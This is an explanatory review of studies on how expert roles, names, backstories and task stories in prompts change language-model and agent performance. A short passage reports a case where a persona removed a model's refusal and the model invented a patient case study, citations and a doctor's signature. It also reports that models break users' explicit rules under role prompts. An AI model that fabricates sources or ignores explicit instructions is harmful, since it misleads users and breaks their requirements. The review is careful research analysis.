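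In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) compared 162 roles with a control prompt that contained only the question. No role did significantly better than the control across 2,410 MMLU questions and four families of open models. Roles from the question's field did only slightly better than other roles.

Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy would rise considerably if someone could pick the best role for each question, though with 162 roles trying a four-option question, at least one will often be right by luck. Their methods for predicting the best role in advance often did no better than choosing one at random. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, report slightly more favorable results, with expert personas often helping or making no difference and occasionally doing harm.

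### A recent claim of a 44-point gain

The strongest recent evidence for expert titles comes from *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 models on seven question sets. The prompts combined an expert role with an instruction to think step by step. The best role prompt beat both baselines in about two-thirds of model-test pairings, by up to 44 points.

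They reported only the best combination of role and prompt layout for each pairing. For the smaller OpenAI models, that meant the best of 24 combinations (eight roles, each in three positions). They chose the winner and scored it on the same questions, so some of the gain must be luck. They ran no significance tests, and they acknowledge that small differences prove little.

The 44-point gain came from Gemma3-12b, whose accuracy on AQuA rose from 23.2% to 67.3% with a role prompt. AQuA questions have five options, so the model's score without a role was barely above chance. Yet it solved over 85% of the problems in another math test without a role. It probably knew how to do the algebra in AQuA but either gave its answers in a form that the scoring program misread or chose a letter before working out the problem. The role prompt may have corrected whichever error it was making.

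A role's name didn't always predict its score. GPT-4o-mini's score on AQuA fell from 78.7% to 20.1% when it was given the role of a poet. As a politician it scored 79.5%, slightly above its best score in an expert role. Replacing "expert" with "amateur" lowered most scores, usually by a few points. Khan and colleagues excluded models trained to reason before they answer, so their results don't cover the type of model that most developers now use for agents.

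### Real requests with and without the role

Multiple-choice questions don't test most of what people ask an engineer or a reviewer to do. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, began with real conversations in which users had given a chatbot a role and then asked for a substantial piece of work. They made two versions of each request, identical except that one omitted the role (for example, the phrase "as a data scientist"). They discarded requests that made no sense without the role.

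They then added the same one to three rules to both versions, such as a ban on commas, a set number of sentences or a required closing phrase. A simulated user continued each conversation for up to five turns. Its follow-up questions depended on the earlier answers, so only the first turn allows a direct comparison of the two versions.

An ordinary program checked the added rules, and an answer passed only if it obeyed all of them. For most other qualities, a large Qwen model wrote three to seven yes-or-no questions about each request, without seeing the role, and then applied the same questions to both answers. If $p$ is the share of questions an answer passes, its score is $s = 1 + 4p$, which runs from 1 to 5. The researchers report the change between the two versions as

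$$\Delta_{\%} = 100 \times \frac{s_{\text{role}} - s_{\text{no role}}}{5}.$$

The checklist scores are divided by 5, but their scale spans only 4 points, so a reported gain of 20 points means that the share of checklist questions passed rose by 25 percentage points. The scores for following rules need no conversion.

| Model | Obeyed every rule: no role → role | Expert depth | Complete, usable procedure | Avoiding unsupported detail |
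|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.9% → 52.4% | +19.8 | +13.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.3% → 53.4% | +18.5 | +12.5 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80.3% → 53.2% | +19.6 | +12.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 84.5% → 55.6% | +19.3 | +16.1 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% → 58.3% | +7.7 | +10.2 | +0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% → 58.0% | −0.2 | −4.7 | −1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% → 60.1% | +10.5 | +3.9 | −1.6 |
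| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% → 58.9% | +1.0 | +3.8 | −0.8 |

Ji and colleagues found that personas raised scores for expert depth by about 19 points in the four Qwen models but didn't change them in Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the small rise in Llama 3.3 70B could be chance. Claude's procedural score fell significantly, and its score for factual accuracy in the field also fell significantly, by 4.6 points. These results are less uniform than the abstract's summary that personas improve expert depth and procedure "across eight models". The researchers also write in the abstract that the gains remain after controlling for length, but they ran that control only on the Qwen models. Among Qwen answers of similar length, the gain in depth was about half as large.

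The loss in rule-following, by contrast, appeared in every model and ranged from 17 to 30 points. It was slightly larger in the biggest Qwen model than in the smallest, so using a more capable model within that family didn't reduce the loss. The models' results were also closer together with a role, when they followed every rule in 52% to 60% of cases, than without one, when they did so in 75% to 89%. Perhaps answers written in a role break certain kinds of rule almost regardless of the model.

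### Why answers in a role break rules

The breakdown by type of rule supports that idea. The largest losses were on rules that govern the whole body of an answer, including required and forbidden words, how often a word appears, length and closing phrases. Losses were smaller on rules about the outer structure, such as adding a title or labelling sections.

One user asked for a regular expression (a search pattern for text) that would find mentions of a 13th-month salary in German, with no commas in the response. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern, which had no commas. As an "analyst", it also introduced the pattern, explained its parts and gave examples, using four commas. It noted that the pattern contained no commas, as the user had asked, but didn't apply the rule to its explanation.

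Longer answers alone don't account for the losses. Using about 33,000 checks, Ji and colleagues estimated that the role lowered the odds of obeying a rule, with an odds ratio of 0.124, where 1 would mean no effect. Adjusting for answer length changed the ratio only to 0.127. In the salary example, the trouble came from writing as an analyst usually does, with explanations in full sentences.

Ji and colleagues measured something different from Hu and colleagues, whose conclusion that expert personas improve format-following seems to conflict with this result. Hu and colleagues used a model to judge whether an answer looked suitable, and one of their successes was an email that gained a subject line and a numbered list of questions. Ji and colleagues used a program to check whether the answer followed the user's instructions literally. A role can help with conventions the user left unstated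 while making the model less likely to obey explicit rules. For an agent whose output goes straight into another program, the explicit rules are usually the ones that matter.

Breaking the rules may also explain part of the gain in depth. One request about a medical data project required a reply of exactly eight sentences. An answer that ignores such a limit has more room for expert detail, and the judge had instructions to disregard broken rules when scoring depth. Comparing answers of similar length removes only some of this advantage, because two answers of the same length can still differ in how much of their text is spent satisfying the rules.

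### Unsupported detail

The changes in unsupported detail were small. The score fell by at most 2.5 points, rose slightly in GPT-5.4, and didn't change significantly in the two largest Qwen models. When the researchers controlled for answer length in the Qwen family, no effect remained. They conclude that longer answers simply contain more claims that could lack support.

Still, in side-by-side comparisons, the judge favoured the role-prompted answer for avoiding unsupported detail only 22% to 36% of the time, depending on the model. Every model's average score was above 4.5 out of 5 with or without a role, so the checklist may be too coarse to detect a small but consistent difference. Of the 321 failures the researchers examined in the largest Qwen model with a role, a third were unsupported statistics and a quarter were names of people or institutions. The judge did not look anything up,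 so some of these details may be true.

Individual cases can be much worse than the averages. One user asked for a detailed medical case study of a patient, with references to images. Without a role, the model refused, partly because the images didn't exist. When given the role of "medical researcher", it wrote the case study. In a later turn it cited an article by "Smith" and "Doe" and signed the document with the name of an invented doctor. The checklist recorded a gain in expertise, with the score for depth rising from 1 to 5, but the score for avoiding unsupported detail fell from 5 to 2.6. The role removed a refusal in this case, whereas a role had caused refusals in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

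### Whether the question is open

Tests of expert titles seem to give opposite results on exams and open-ended requests. Olea, Tucker and colleagues offer a way to compare the two in *Evaluating Persona Prompting for Question Answering Tasks*. They rated nine sets of questions for "openness", which combines how many correct answers a question has with how many ways those answers could be expressed. "Which is a species of fish? Tope or Rope" has low openness, while a request for job ideas for a 62-year-old man has very high openness.

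One study tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 with no persona, with a fixed persona, and with an expert persona that the model invented for each question. On multiple-choice questions, the differences were small and inconsistent. GPT-4 correctly answered 94% of a set of school science questions in all three conditions. On open questions, the invented experts did better. GPT-4's average mark rose from 7.22 to 8.12 out of 10 for financial advice, and from 6.50 to 7.14 for brainstorming and creative writing.

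The fixed persona, an "incredibly intelligent researcher", helped far less than the invented experts. It raised GPT-4's score for financial advice to only 7.42 and lowered its score on a set of long, varied tasks from 5.69 to 5.27. The invented experts were based on the question, so their descriptions may have contained ideas for the answer, as those in *ExpertPrompting* did. The gains in Olea and colleagues are therefore weak evidence that an expert title alone helps.

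*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used open-ended questions and scored several qualities of the answers separately. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 questions in fields such as medicine, law and technology, and Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the answers out of 5. A plain expert title raised the score for depth from 3.64 to 3.82 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72. Accuracy stayed at 4.05. A more elaborate role, chosen by a second model to suit the question, raised depth further, to 3.92, and lowered clarity further, to 4.55.

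The average score across all the qualities was nearly the same without a role (4.39), with the plain title (4.37) and with the chosen role (4.38). When users wanted advice, for example about chest pain, the chosen role scored slightly higher than no role (4.40 against 4.38). When they wanted an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, it scored lower (4.32 against 4.44). Xiao and colleagues suggest that people seeking advice benefit from the caution and structure of an expert's reply, while people seeking an explanation want plain language.

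The two bodies of evidence are therefore compatible. An expert title tends to make an answer longer, more technical and more thorough in appearance. These changes don't raise the score on a multiple-choice test that grades only the chosen letter, but they can raise it more as questions become more open-ended. Neither kind of test gives good evidence that the title makes the content more correct. None of these studies tested the top models in vendors' current guides, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, so the size of the effects on those models is unknown.

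### What a language model can judge

Almost all the gains in open-ended work were measured using a language model as the judge. Such a judge can check thousands of answers against the same checklist for features such as a warning about a drug interaction or a complete set of steps. Ji and colleagues had three people apply the checklists to 100 pairs of answers without knowing which answers came from prompts with a role. Their agreement with the judge, corrected for chance, was between 0.60 and 0.70, about the same as their agreement with each other (0.62).

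That result supports the judge's use of the checklist, but it can't show that the checklist captures expertise, since a language model also wrote the checklist. A cardiologist might consider some of the items trivial and notice a dangerous omission that the list doesn't cover. Four models used the same checklist to score the same 200 pairs of answers from the largest Qwen model, and all four gave the role-prompted answers higher marks for procedure. For correctness in the field, the Qwen and Gemini judges rated the role-prompted answers slightly higher, while the GPT and Claude judges rated them lower.

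The reference answer can also be a poor standard. Olea and colleagues had GPT-4 grade each open answer by its similarity to a single reference answer, which for financial advice was a Reddit reply. For the 62-year-old looking for work, that reply suggested driving a truck. An answer that sensibly recommended bookkeeping could lose marks for differing from it, and this problem is worst for questions with the most good answers.

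Even if judges aren't told which prompt produced an answer, the text may reveal the role by opening with a phrase like "As an analyst, I will". Xu and colleagues deleted such openings before judging. Other traces of the role may remain in an answer's vocabulary and structure, and removing them would change the answer.

A model judging answers can favor wrong ones because of their length and format. In an early version of PRISM, Mistral-7B scored its own answers one at a time and rated the answer written under a mathematician persona above the plain one in 68 of 100 cases. On MT-Bench, where a larger model was the judge, the same persona lowered Mistral-7B's mathematics score from 9.05 to 6.10. A developer relying on the first set of scores would have kept a persona that lowered the MT-Bench score. Hu and colleagues responded by having the model compare the answers side by side in both orders,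 which makes the verdict less dependent on length and position.

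## Effects of personal details, backstories and the story of the task

An expert title names a skill that the task may require, but many personas also include a name, a nationality or a life history. CrewAI requires a backstory for every agent. These details are irrelevant to whether a database query is correct, so ideally they wouldn't affect the agent's accuracy. An agent may also approach the same choices differently depending on the story of the task. For example, tracing a disease and tracing a server fault can both involve choosing between reading, asking and testing.

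### What a persona ought to change

*Principled Personas*, which found expert titles mostly helpful or harmless, also tested details that have no connection with the task. Names are a practical example, since MetaGPT and other systems give their agents names. Luz de Araujo and colleagues began by defining what a persona ought to do. If $M(p, T)$ is a model's accuracy on task $T$ with persona $p$, and $\varnothing$ means no persona, then the persona's advantage is

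$$\mathrm{Adv}(p, T) = M(p, T) - M(\varnothing, T).$$

An expert in the subject should have an advantage of zero or more. An irrelevant detail should have an advantage of exactly zero, and to test this the researchers take the worst result in a set $I$ of irrelevant personas:

$$\mathrm{Rob}(I, T) = \min_{p \in I} \mathrm{Adv}(p, T).$$

They call this robustness. To test fidelity, they check whether details that should matter affect scores in the expected order, with a graduate outscoring someone who left school early. They measure this with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the expected order minus the share in the reverse order. Three levels of expertise give three pairs, so if two are in the expected order and one is reversed, $\tau = (2 - 1)/3 \approx 0.33$.

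These tests used nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The 27 tasks contained 21,575 questions on facts, logic and mathematics, all with answers that a program could check.

Expert personas did no significant harm in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The best results came when a second model invented experts for each question, at three levels of specialisation. For a question about two colliding carts, these might be experts in physics, in classical mechanics and in elastic collisions. Llama-3.1-70B never did significantly worse with these experts, and the middle level of specialisation improved its accuracy in 37% of tasks. With the most specialised expert, Gemma-2-27B did worse in 22% of tasks and better in half as many. Fixed titles such as "expert in physics" produced no significant average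 gain.

As in *ExpertPrompting*, the invented descriptions could contain hints. In one task, the model has to answer from a passage that contradicts the facts. For this task, the researchers showed the persona-writing model a sample expert who was skilled at applying information from a passage "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge". That description includes an instruction for doing the task.

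### Names and favourite colours

To test robustness, Luz de Araujo and colleagues added a single sentence to the prompt, giving the model one of 12 names (such as Fatima or Gustavo) or one of six favourite colours. The worst name or colour differed significantly from the baseline in 14% to 59% of tasks. Most of these differences were losses, and the largest was almost 30 percentage points. But in 3% to 14% of tasks, every name or every colour did better than no persona. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

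Picking the worst of several results makes a false loss more likely, even when names and colours have no effect. Suppose the comparisons are independent and each has a 2.5% chance of showing a false loss. The worst of 12 names would then show a false loss in about 26% of tasks, and the worst of six colours in about 14%. The study's lowest figure, 14% for colours in the smallest Qwen model, is no more than chance would produce under these assumptions, but the 59% for colours in Llama-3.1-70B is far higher. A separate regression, which didn't select the worst case, also found a significant average loss from names and colours.

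It is less clear that identity caused the loss. The study has no control with an unrelated sentence, such as a remark about the weather, which might cause the same loss. It also used pattern matching to extract the answers, so some losses may reflect a change in how the model formatted its answer.

The accuracy of the largest Llama and Gemma models followed the expected order of education levels in 51% to 88% of tasks. The smaller models and all the Qwen models mostly showed no significant order. More specialised experts seldom did reliably better than broader ones, with no significant order in 74% to 88% of tasks. On average, each extra step of education added 0.7 points of accuracy, each step of specialisation 0.8, and each step closer to the task's subject 0.2. The role names predicted the direction of the change, but a developer would hardly notice changes that small.

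The researchers tried three remedies. One added written rules to the prompt, including that attributes irrelevant to the task should not influence the model's reasoning. Another had the model answer without a persona and then revise the answer in character. The third combined the two. Across all nine models, the remedies weakened the advantage of expert personas and didn't improve robustness. But in the two models with 70 billion parameters or more, they preserved that advantage and brought the effect of names and colours closer to zero. Revision also tended to keep the model close to its first answer, so relevant details such as education had less effect. Developers can avoid the effect of names and colours more simply by leaving them out of the persona.

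### Demographic identities in agents

*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava et al., 2023) tested four models on 24 sets of questions, using 19 personas defined by race, gender, religion, disability or politics. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 33% lower, in relative terms, as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one. Refusals to answer made up 58% of its errors as a disabled person. It often cited the disability as the reason, although it rejected the same stereotype when asked about it directly. GPT-4-Turbo showed the least bias, but it still did significantly worse on at least one set of questions with 42% of the personas.

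This result was partly to be expected, since one of the three prompt wordings told the model to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities". But in a control condition where the persona was simply "a human", accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy with no persona instruction. The losses therefore came from the identities rather than from the instruction to adopt a persona.

Cao, Sun and Yue (2025), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, extended the question to agents that act over many steps. They used 23 personas covering gender, race or origin, religion and profession. Three models (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) attempted five kinds of task: playing a card game, doing household chores in a text-based simulation, shopping on a simulated website, running commands on a computer and querying databases.

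Cao and colleagues assigned each persona through a short exchange placed before the task. The user tells the model that from now on it is, for example, a farmer, and the model replies that it is happy to help and invites a question. The baseline had no such exchange. The table shows the scores for the six personas defined by race or origin. The test sizes come from *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), the collection from which the tasks were taken.

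| Task | Standard test size | GPT-4o-mini: baseline → range with personas | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 20 | 78.2 → 59.1 to 70.9 | 71.2 → 45.0 to 77.0 | 61.7 → 37.9 to 57.9 |
| Household chores | 50 | 52.0 → 46.0 to 56.0 | 86.0 → 86.0 to 92.0 | 72.0 → 70.0 to 76.0 |
| Computer commands | 144 | 34.0 → 31.9 to 38.2 | 31.9 → 31.9 to 38.2 | 45.8 → 43.1 to 49.3 |
| Shopping | 200 | 58.2 → 57.2 to 58.9 | 57.0 → 56.7 to 58.5 | 60.6 → 60.2 to 63.6 |
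| Database queries | 300 | 50.7 → 48.0 to 51.3 | 33.7 → 32.7 to 33.7 | 55.7 → 54.3 to 56.7 |

DeepSeek-V3's score in the card game fell from 71.2 to 45.0 when it was given the persona of a person "from Africa". Cao and colleagues describe this in their abstract as a 26.2% degradation, but the score fell by 26.2 points, or 37% of the baseline. Most scores on the technical tasks changed by only a few points. They conclude that personas disrupt strategic reasoning more than technical work, and that some of the changes mirror social stereotypes.

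### How much of the fall is noise

Chance could produce much of the same pattern, because the scores vary most on the tasks with the fewest test items. The household scores move in steps of two points, as they would with 50 episodes. The scores for computer commands and database queries also fit the standard test sizes (34.0% is 49 of 144), so the card game test probably used the standard 20 games.

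With 50 episodes and a success rate of 52%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{50}} \approx 0.07,$$

or 7 points. All the household changes in the table are smaller than that. Using the same episodes in every condition removes some of the uncertainty, and Cao and colleagues set the models to choose the most probable text each time. But a slightly different prompt can still send a long task down another path. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) notes that household-task outcomes can vary substantially between runs even on the same input. Cao and colleagues give no repeated runs or confidence intervals.

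The evidence for the claims about stereotypes is especially weak. GPT-4o-mini's household score fell to 88% of its baseline with a male persona, which the researchers link to stereotypes about domestic competence. The baseline was 26 successes in 50 episodes (52%), so the fall amounts to about three episodes. With a female persona, the model succeeded in about two more episodes than the baseline.

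The card game is even noisier. Each side has four fish with different abilities, and the agent plays against a simple program. According to Liu and colleagues, the standard score weights win rate at 70% and damage dealt at 30%, so losing one more game in 20 lowers the score by at least 3.5 points. For a player who wins 70% of the time, the standard error on the win rate over 20 games is about 10 points, and the error on the difference between two such results is larger. A fall of 26 points is still large, but it is the largest that Cao and colleagues found in 69 card-game comparisons.

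Noise alone does not easily explain the direction of the changes. In 17 of the 18 card-game results in the table, the score with a persona was below the baseline. The average fall was 11 points in GPT-4o-mini, 12 in DeepSeek-V3 and 14 in Qwen3-235B. It seems unlikely that all three models were lucky in their baseline games.

A simpler explanation may be the exchange that introduced the persona, which appeared in every persona run but in no baseline run. It presents the session as a conversation in which a helpful assistant waits for a question, whereas the card game requires moves in a fixed format, and an agent that fails five times to produce a legal move loses. The exchange could therefore lower the score under any persona by making the agent's output chattier. Counting illegal moves would show whether this happened. Some religious personas beat the baseline in DeepSeek-V3 despite the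 same exchange, though with 20 games that could be chance.

A run with the exchange and a neutral identity, like the "human" in Gupta and colleagues, would separate these explanations. Without that run, the experiment shows that something in the added text probably changed how the agents played cards, but it gives much weaker evidence that a particular race, religion or gender caused the change.

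### Three stories for one set of decisions

In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) compared the influence of a persona with that of the task's story. They built three investigation games with the same underlying structure. In the first, a student traces a disease on a tropical island; in the second, a support engineer traces an IT fault; and in the third, a detective investigates a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion.

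Each game has six locations, seven scenarios and four stages. The agent must classify, identify, trace and resolve the problem, one step per stage. Each turn, it can read a document, talk to a character, run a test or move, but it can use each source only once per stage. Between stages, the software clears the context and carries forward only the previous answer.

Each of the ten personas described a style of learning, such as "methodical", "confident" or "prefers learning through conversation", in about 80 words, with a short reminder at each stage. Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B played every combination of persona, game and scenario three times, for 1,890 sessions in total. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind those developers now use for agents.

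The story made a large difference to what the agents did. GPT-4o divided its actions as follows, with the rest spent on moving.

| Story | Agent's role | Reading | Talking | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Student | 24% | 29% | 6% |
| IT fault | Support engineer | 58% | 6% | 7% |
| Theft | Detective | 39% | 18% | 19% |

The other two models also talked most in the disease game, read most in the IT game and tested most in the theft game. Wang and colleagues call this tendency a narrative prior, meaning a habit that the story triggers regardless of which decisions the task requires. They think it comes from the training text, where medical stories contain many consultations and IT stories contain a lot of documentation.

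To compare the story with the persona, they calculated the share of the variation in each kind of action that goes with each factor:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between the groups}}{\text{total variation}}.$$

For reading, talking and testing, the story's share was 5 to 31 times the persona's. The exception was moving between locations, where the persona's share was slightly larger in Llama (0.25 against 0.21). A classifier given 16 measurements of an agent's behaviour could identify the story almost every time and the persona in 25% to 41% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing.

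The habit doesn't seem to depend on the wording of the actions. When the researchers replaced words such as "read" and "talk" with meaningless codes, GPT-4o's share of talking in the disease game rose from 31% to 52%. They also predicted that a fourth game, about a kitchen inspector, would produce more talking than the average of the other three, because stories about cooking involve a lot of collaboration. The share of talking in that game was 21%, compared with an average of 18% in the others.

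### What the comparison leaves open

The agent's role changes with the story, from student to engineer to detective, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the plot from that of the role label. The IT game also has five characters to talk to, whereas the other two have seven. That might explain a small difference in how much the agent talks, but hardly a fivefold one.

The figure of 5 to 31 times also depends on the personas in the comparison. Wang and colleagues used descriptions of personality rather than instructions because they wanted to know whether a developer can rely on personality to carry over between tasks. When they told GPT-4o to devote at least 60% of its actions to reading, talking or testing, the chosen action became more common in eight of nine cases, and sometimes much more common. The story still affected how far the agent complied, and in the theft game the instruction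 to test more had no effect.

Personas made a large difference to success within a single story. In the most extreme case, changing the persona moved the success rate from 0% to 100%, though each persona had only 21 sessions per game with each model. A developer who tested one agent in one setting could therefore correctly find that the persona mattered a great deal, but would be wrong to expect the same effect after moving the agent to a different kind of work.

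It is less certain whether narrative priors do harm. In the IT game, agents that read more succeeded more often in all three models, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.35, so reading looks useful there. In the disease game, talking correlated with failure in GPT-4o (−0.29) but with success in Llama (+0.18). In the theft game, testing correlated with failure in GPT-OSS-120B (−0.25) and slightly in Llama (−0.14), and was almost unrelated to success in GPT-4o. These correlations don't show what caused the failures, since an agent may talk to more people because it is already stuck.

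### Measuring whether a persona carries over

Wang and colleagues measure how well a persona survives a change of story with a Behavioral Consistency Index (BCI). For each game, they express a persona's behaviour as distances from the average of all ten personas, in standard deviations. They then correlate the persona's profile in each pair of games and average the three correlations:

$$\mathrm{BCI} = \frac{r_{12} + r_{13} + r_{23}}{3}.$$

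Suppose the personas spend an average of 29% of their actions on talking in the disease game and 6% in the IT game, with a standard deviation of 5 points in both. A sociable persona that spends 34% of its actions on talking in the disease game and 10% in the IT game scores +1.0 and +0.8. It talks far less in the IT game, but more than average in both games.

The real index uses 16 measurements, but this example uses three. Suppose the persona's scores for talking, reading and moving are (1.0, −0.5, −0.5) in the disease game and (0.8, −0.4, −0.4) in the IT game. These profiles have the same shape, so their correlation is 1. If the persona shifts toward reading in the theft game, with scores of (−0.5, 1.0, −0.5), that profile's correlation with each of the others is −0.5. The index is the average of the three correlations, $(1 - 0.5 - 0.5)/3 = 0$, even though the persona was perfectly consistent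 in two of the games.

The persona that prefers conversation was the most consistent, averaging 0.44 across the three models. Scores depended heavily on the model, with the "confident" persona scoring 0.73 in Llama and −0.15 in GPT-OSS-120B. A classifier trained to recognise personas in one story and tested in another was right 10.4% of the time, barely better than guessing.

### Action words and behavioural anchors

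The explanation may be that "conversation" in the conversational persona corresponds to an action the agent can take in every game, whereas "high-level thinking" corresponds to none. Wang and colleagues call this link between a word and an action a behavioural anchor. To test the idea, they rewrote the persona without its action words, changing "Strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion" to "Values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making". GPT-4o played 63 sessions with each version.

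The index fell from 0.22 to 0.01, the 95% reduction reported in the abstract. The percentage makes the change look larger than it is, because the starting value was small. When the researchers shuffled the persona labels at random, 5% of the shuffles gave an index above 0.33, so the original persona's 0.22 in this model wasn't clearly above chance. Most of the fall came from one pair of games, IT and theft, whose correlation dropped from 0.76 to 0.22.

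The drop is unlikely to be chance ($p = 0.034$), and the rewritten persona talked less, relative to the others, in all three games. But the rewrite both removed the action words and replaced plain English with jargon. A plain version without the action words, such as "likes to work with others", would be a better test. The researchers repeated the experiment on a persona that tries to cover every source, and its index fell from 0.86 to 0.37. The 0.86 conflicts with their table for GPT-4o, which gives the same persona an index of about zero, so the repeat adds little evidence.

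Two other results complicate the idea that action words make a persona carry over. The number of action words in a description did not significantly predict how well the persona carried over. The "quick" persona had none and ranked second on the index, while the one that covers every source had four and ranked ninth. A different count explained 65% of the variation in the index, but it counted behaviours in which a persona differed from the average in the same direction in every game. The index measures much the same thing, so the strong relationship is partly a result of how the two measures are defined.

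Still, Wang and colleagues' advice to write "prioritize reading documents" instead of "be thorough" is sensible. The best support comes from the experiment in which direct instructions changed the agents' actions far more reliably than the personality descriptions did.

Some habits belong to the underlying model and persist across tasks. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 27,803 records of agents at work, from 80 models, after statistically removing the effects of the task and the harness. Of 318 features of the agents' actions and language, 79 were stable enough, and differed enough between models, to count as traits. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 planned the most. The models' answers to personality questionnaires barely predicted these traits, with an average correlation of 0.11. The study didn't test personas, but this result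 suggests that asking an agent whether it is careful is a poor way to check whether a "careful" persona has worked.

### Backstories for simulated populations

The best evidence for long backstories comes from a different use, in which researchers want a model to answer surveys as a whole population would. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, argue that a list of facts about age, race and income leaves out most of what shapes a person's opinions. A life story also conveys values and a way of speaking. One of their examples is a person in their sixties who grew up poor in the backwoods and remembers their mother spending food money on roses.

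In the Anthology method, a model first writes about 10,000 life stories in response to an open request such as "Tell me about yourself." It then answers demographic questions several times as each narrator, which gives the probability that the narrator belongs to each age group, income level and so on. The researchers match the narrators to real survey respondents with similar characteristics. Finally, the model takes the survey with each matched story and the respondent's demographic details in its context.

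Moon and colleagues compared the simulated answers with three surveys by the Pew Research Center. Their main measure, the Wasserstein distance, reflects how many simulated answers would have to move along the scale, and how far, to match the real results. On the survey about biomedical and food issues, Llama-3-70B had a distance of 0.227 with backstories and 0.238 with the better of two demographic lists. Two random halves of the real respondents differed by 0.057, which is the distance expected of a perfect simulation, so the backstories closed about 6% of the gap between the better demographic list and a perfect simulation.

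The improvements of up to 18% and 27% claimed in the abstract sound much larger, but in the section on matching, those percentages are for a different comparison, between well-matched backstories and randomly assigned ones. Backstories also were not always better, since on the politics survey the other model, Mixtral-8x22B, came closer to the real answers with a short biography (0.359) than with any kind of backstory (0.378 at best).

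A newer paper, *Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026), found clearer gains from backstories. The team built a public platform on the same method and repeated the three surveys with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. On the biomedical survey, the distance was 0.147 with backstories and 0.235 with the better list. Backstories also gave smaller distances on the other two surveys. The two research teams overlap, so this isn't an independent replication. Yu and colleagues state that their system doesn't replace studies with human participants.

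Anthology uses models that have only been pretrained. Moon and colleagues call chat models "completely unsuitable" for writing the stories, because post-training pushes them towards one helpful, unemotional voice. Agent frameworks run on post-trained models, and internal measurements show that these models' default character persists under a role prompt. Even if Anthology's gains are real, they may not carry over to the backstory field in CrewAI.

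### Invented detail and real evidence

A model that invents a person's details can add its own leanings to them. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated about a million personas with six open models. The simplest personas contained only census data, such as age, sex, race and state. Others added attributes that a model filled in, and for the most elaborate, a model wrote a free description.

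The more of each persona the model wrote, the further the simulated opinions moved from the real ones. In one simulation of the 2024 US presidential election with Llama 3.1 70B, the most elaborate personas voted Democratic in every state. The same leftward drift appeared in simulations of 2016 and 2020, although the real results were probably in the training data. Model-written personas also preferred *La La Land* to *Transformers* and an expensive green car to a cheaper one. The persona descriptions became more positive as they grew longer. Moon and colleagues avoid chat models partly because the opinions those models produce lean liberal, which is consistent with this result.

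*Anthology*'s stories are fiction too, but other researchers have used information from real people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Park and colleagues in which agents drew on interviews and surveys. The agents matched people's answers 86% as well as the people matched their own when asked again, compared with 74% for agents given only demographics. In the 2026 paper's own tests, however, replacing a short list of facts about each person with a written summary increased one Qwen model's error from 20.5 to 29.2.

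More information about a person doesn't always improve predictions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an accuracy of 0.748 for simulated people with full personas and 0.746 for those with demographics only, a difference well within chance. The full personas predicted slightly better how individuals differ from one another. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes an analysis in which 500 of a person's own earlier answers did no better than demographics alone (0.757 against 0.765).

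Averaging over all questions may hide a benefit from personal details, because most people give the same answer to many questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) found that full information raised accuracy over basic demographics by 8.6 points on hard questions and by only 2.2 on easy ones. Giving the models a person's raw past answers also worked better than giving them a summary. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) found that the evidence also has to come from a relevant area, since personas built from behaviour in an unrelated one rarely beat a prompt that named a single demographic attribute.

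A developer who fills in a backstory field usually has no such evidence. The closest parallel is an experiment in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 6,000 first-person profiles about work, household and daily life, each from only four facts. Adding the profiles changed the simulated answers and, on some measures, brought them closer to the real ones, but the profiles contained no new information about anyone.

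### Survey answers and good work

A backstory that is perfect for simulating survey answers could still be poor for an agent doing a job, because the agent's output has to be correct and useful, while a simulation succeeds when its answers have the same distribution as people's answers, including their mistakes, prejudices and disagreements.

Suppose 60% of adults answer a true-or-false science question correctly. A perfect simulation of those adults would get it wrong 40% of the time. A model that always answers correctly is a better science assistant but a worse simulation, because its answers are at a distance of 0.4 from the adults' real answers. Making the simulation more realistic would lower its score on a science exam.

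Variety is useful in a survey simulation, where the simulated respondents should disagree in the same proportions as the people they represent, but a company that runs a code reviewer repeatedly on the same faulty change wants it to report the same fault every time. A backstory that makes each reviewer more distinct could therefore make the reviews less reliable.

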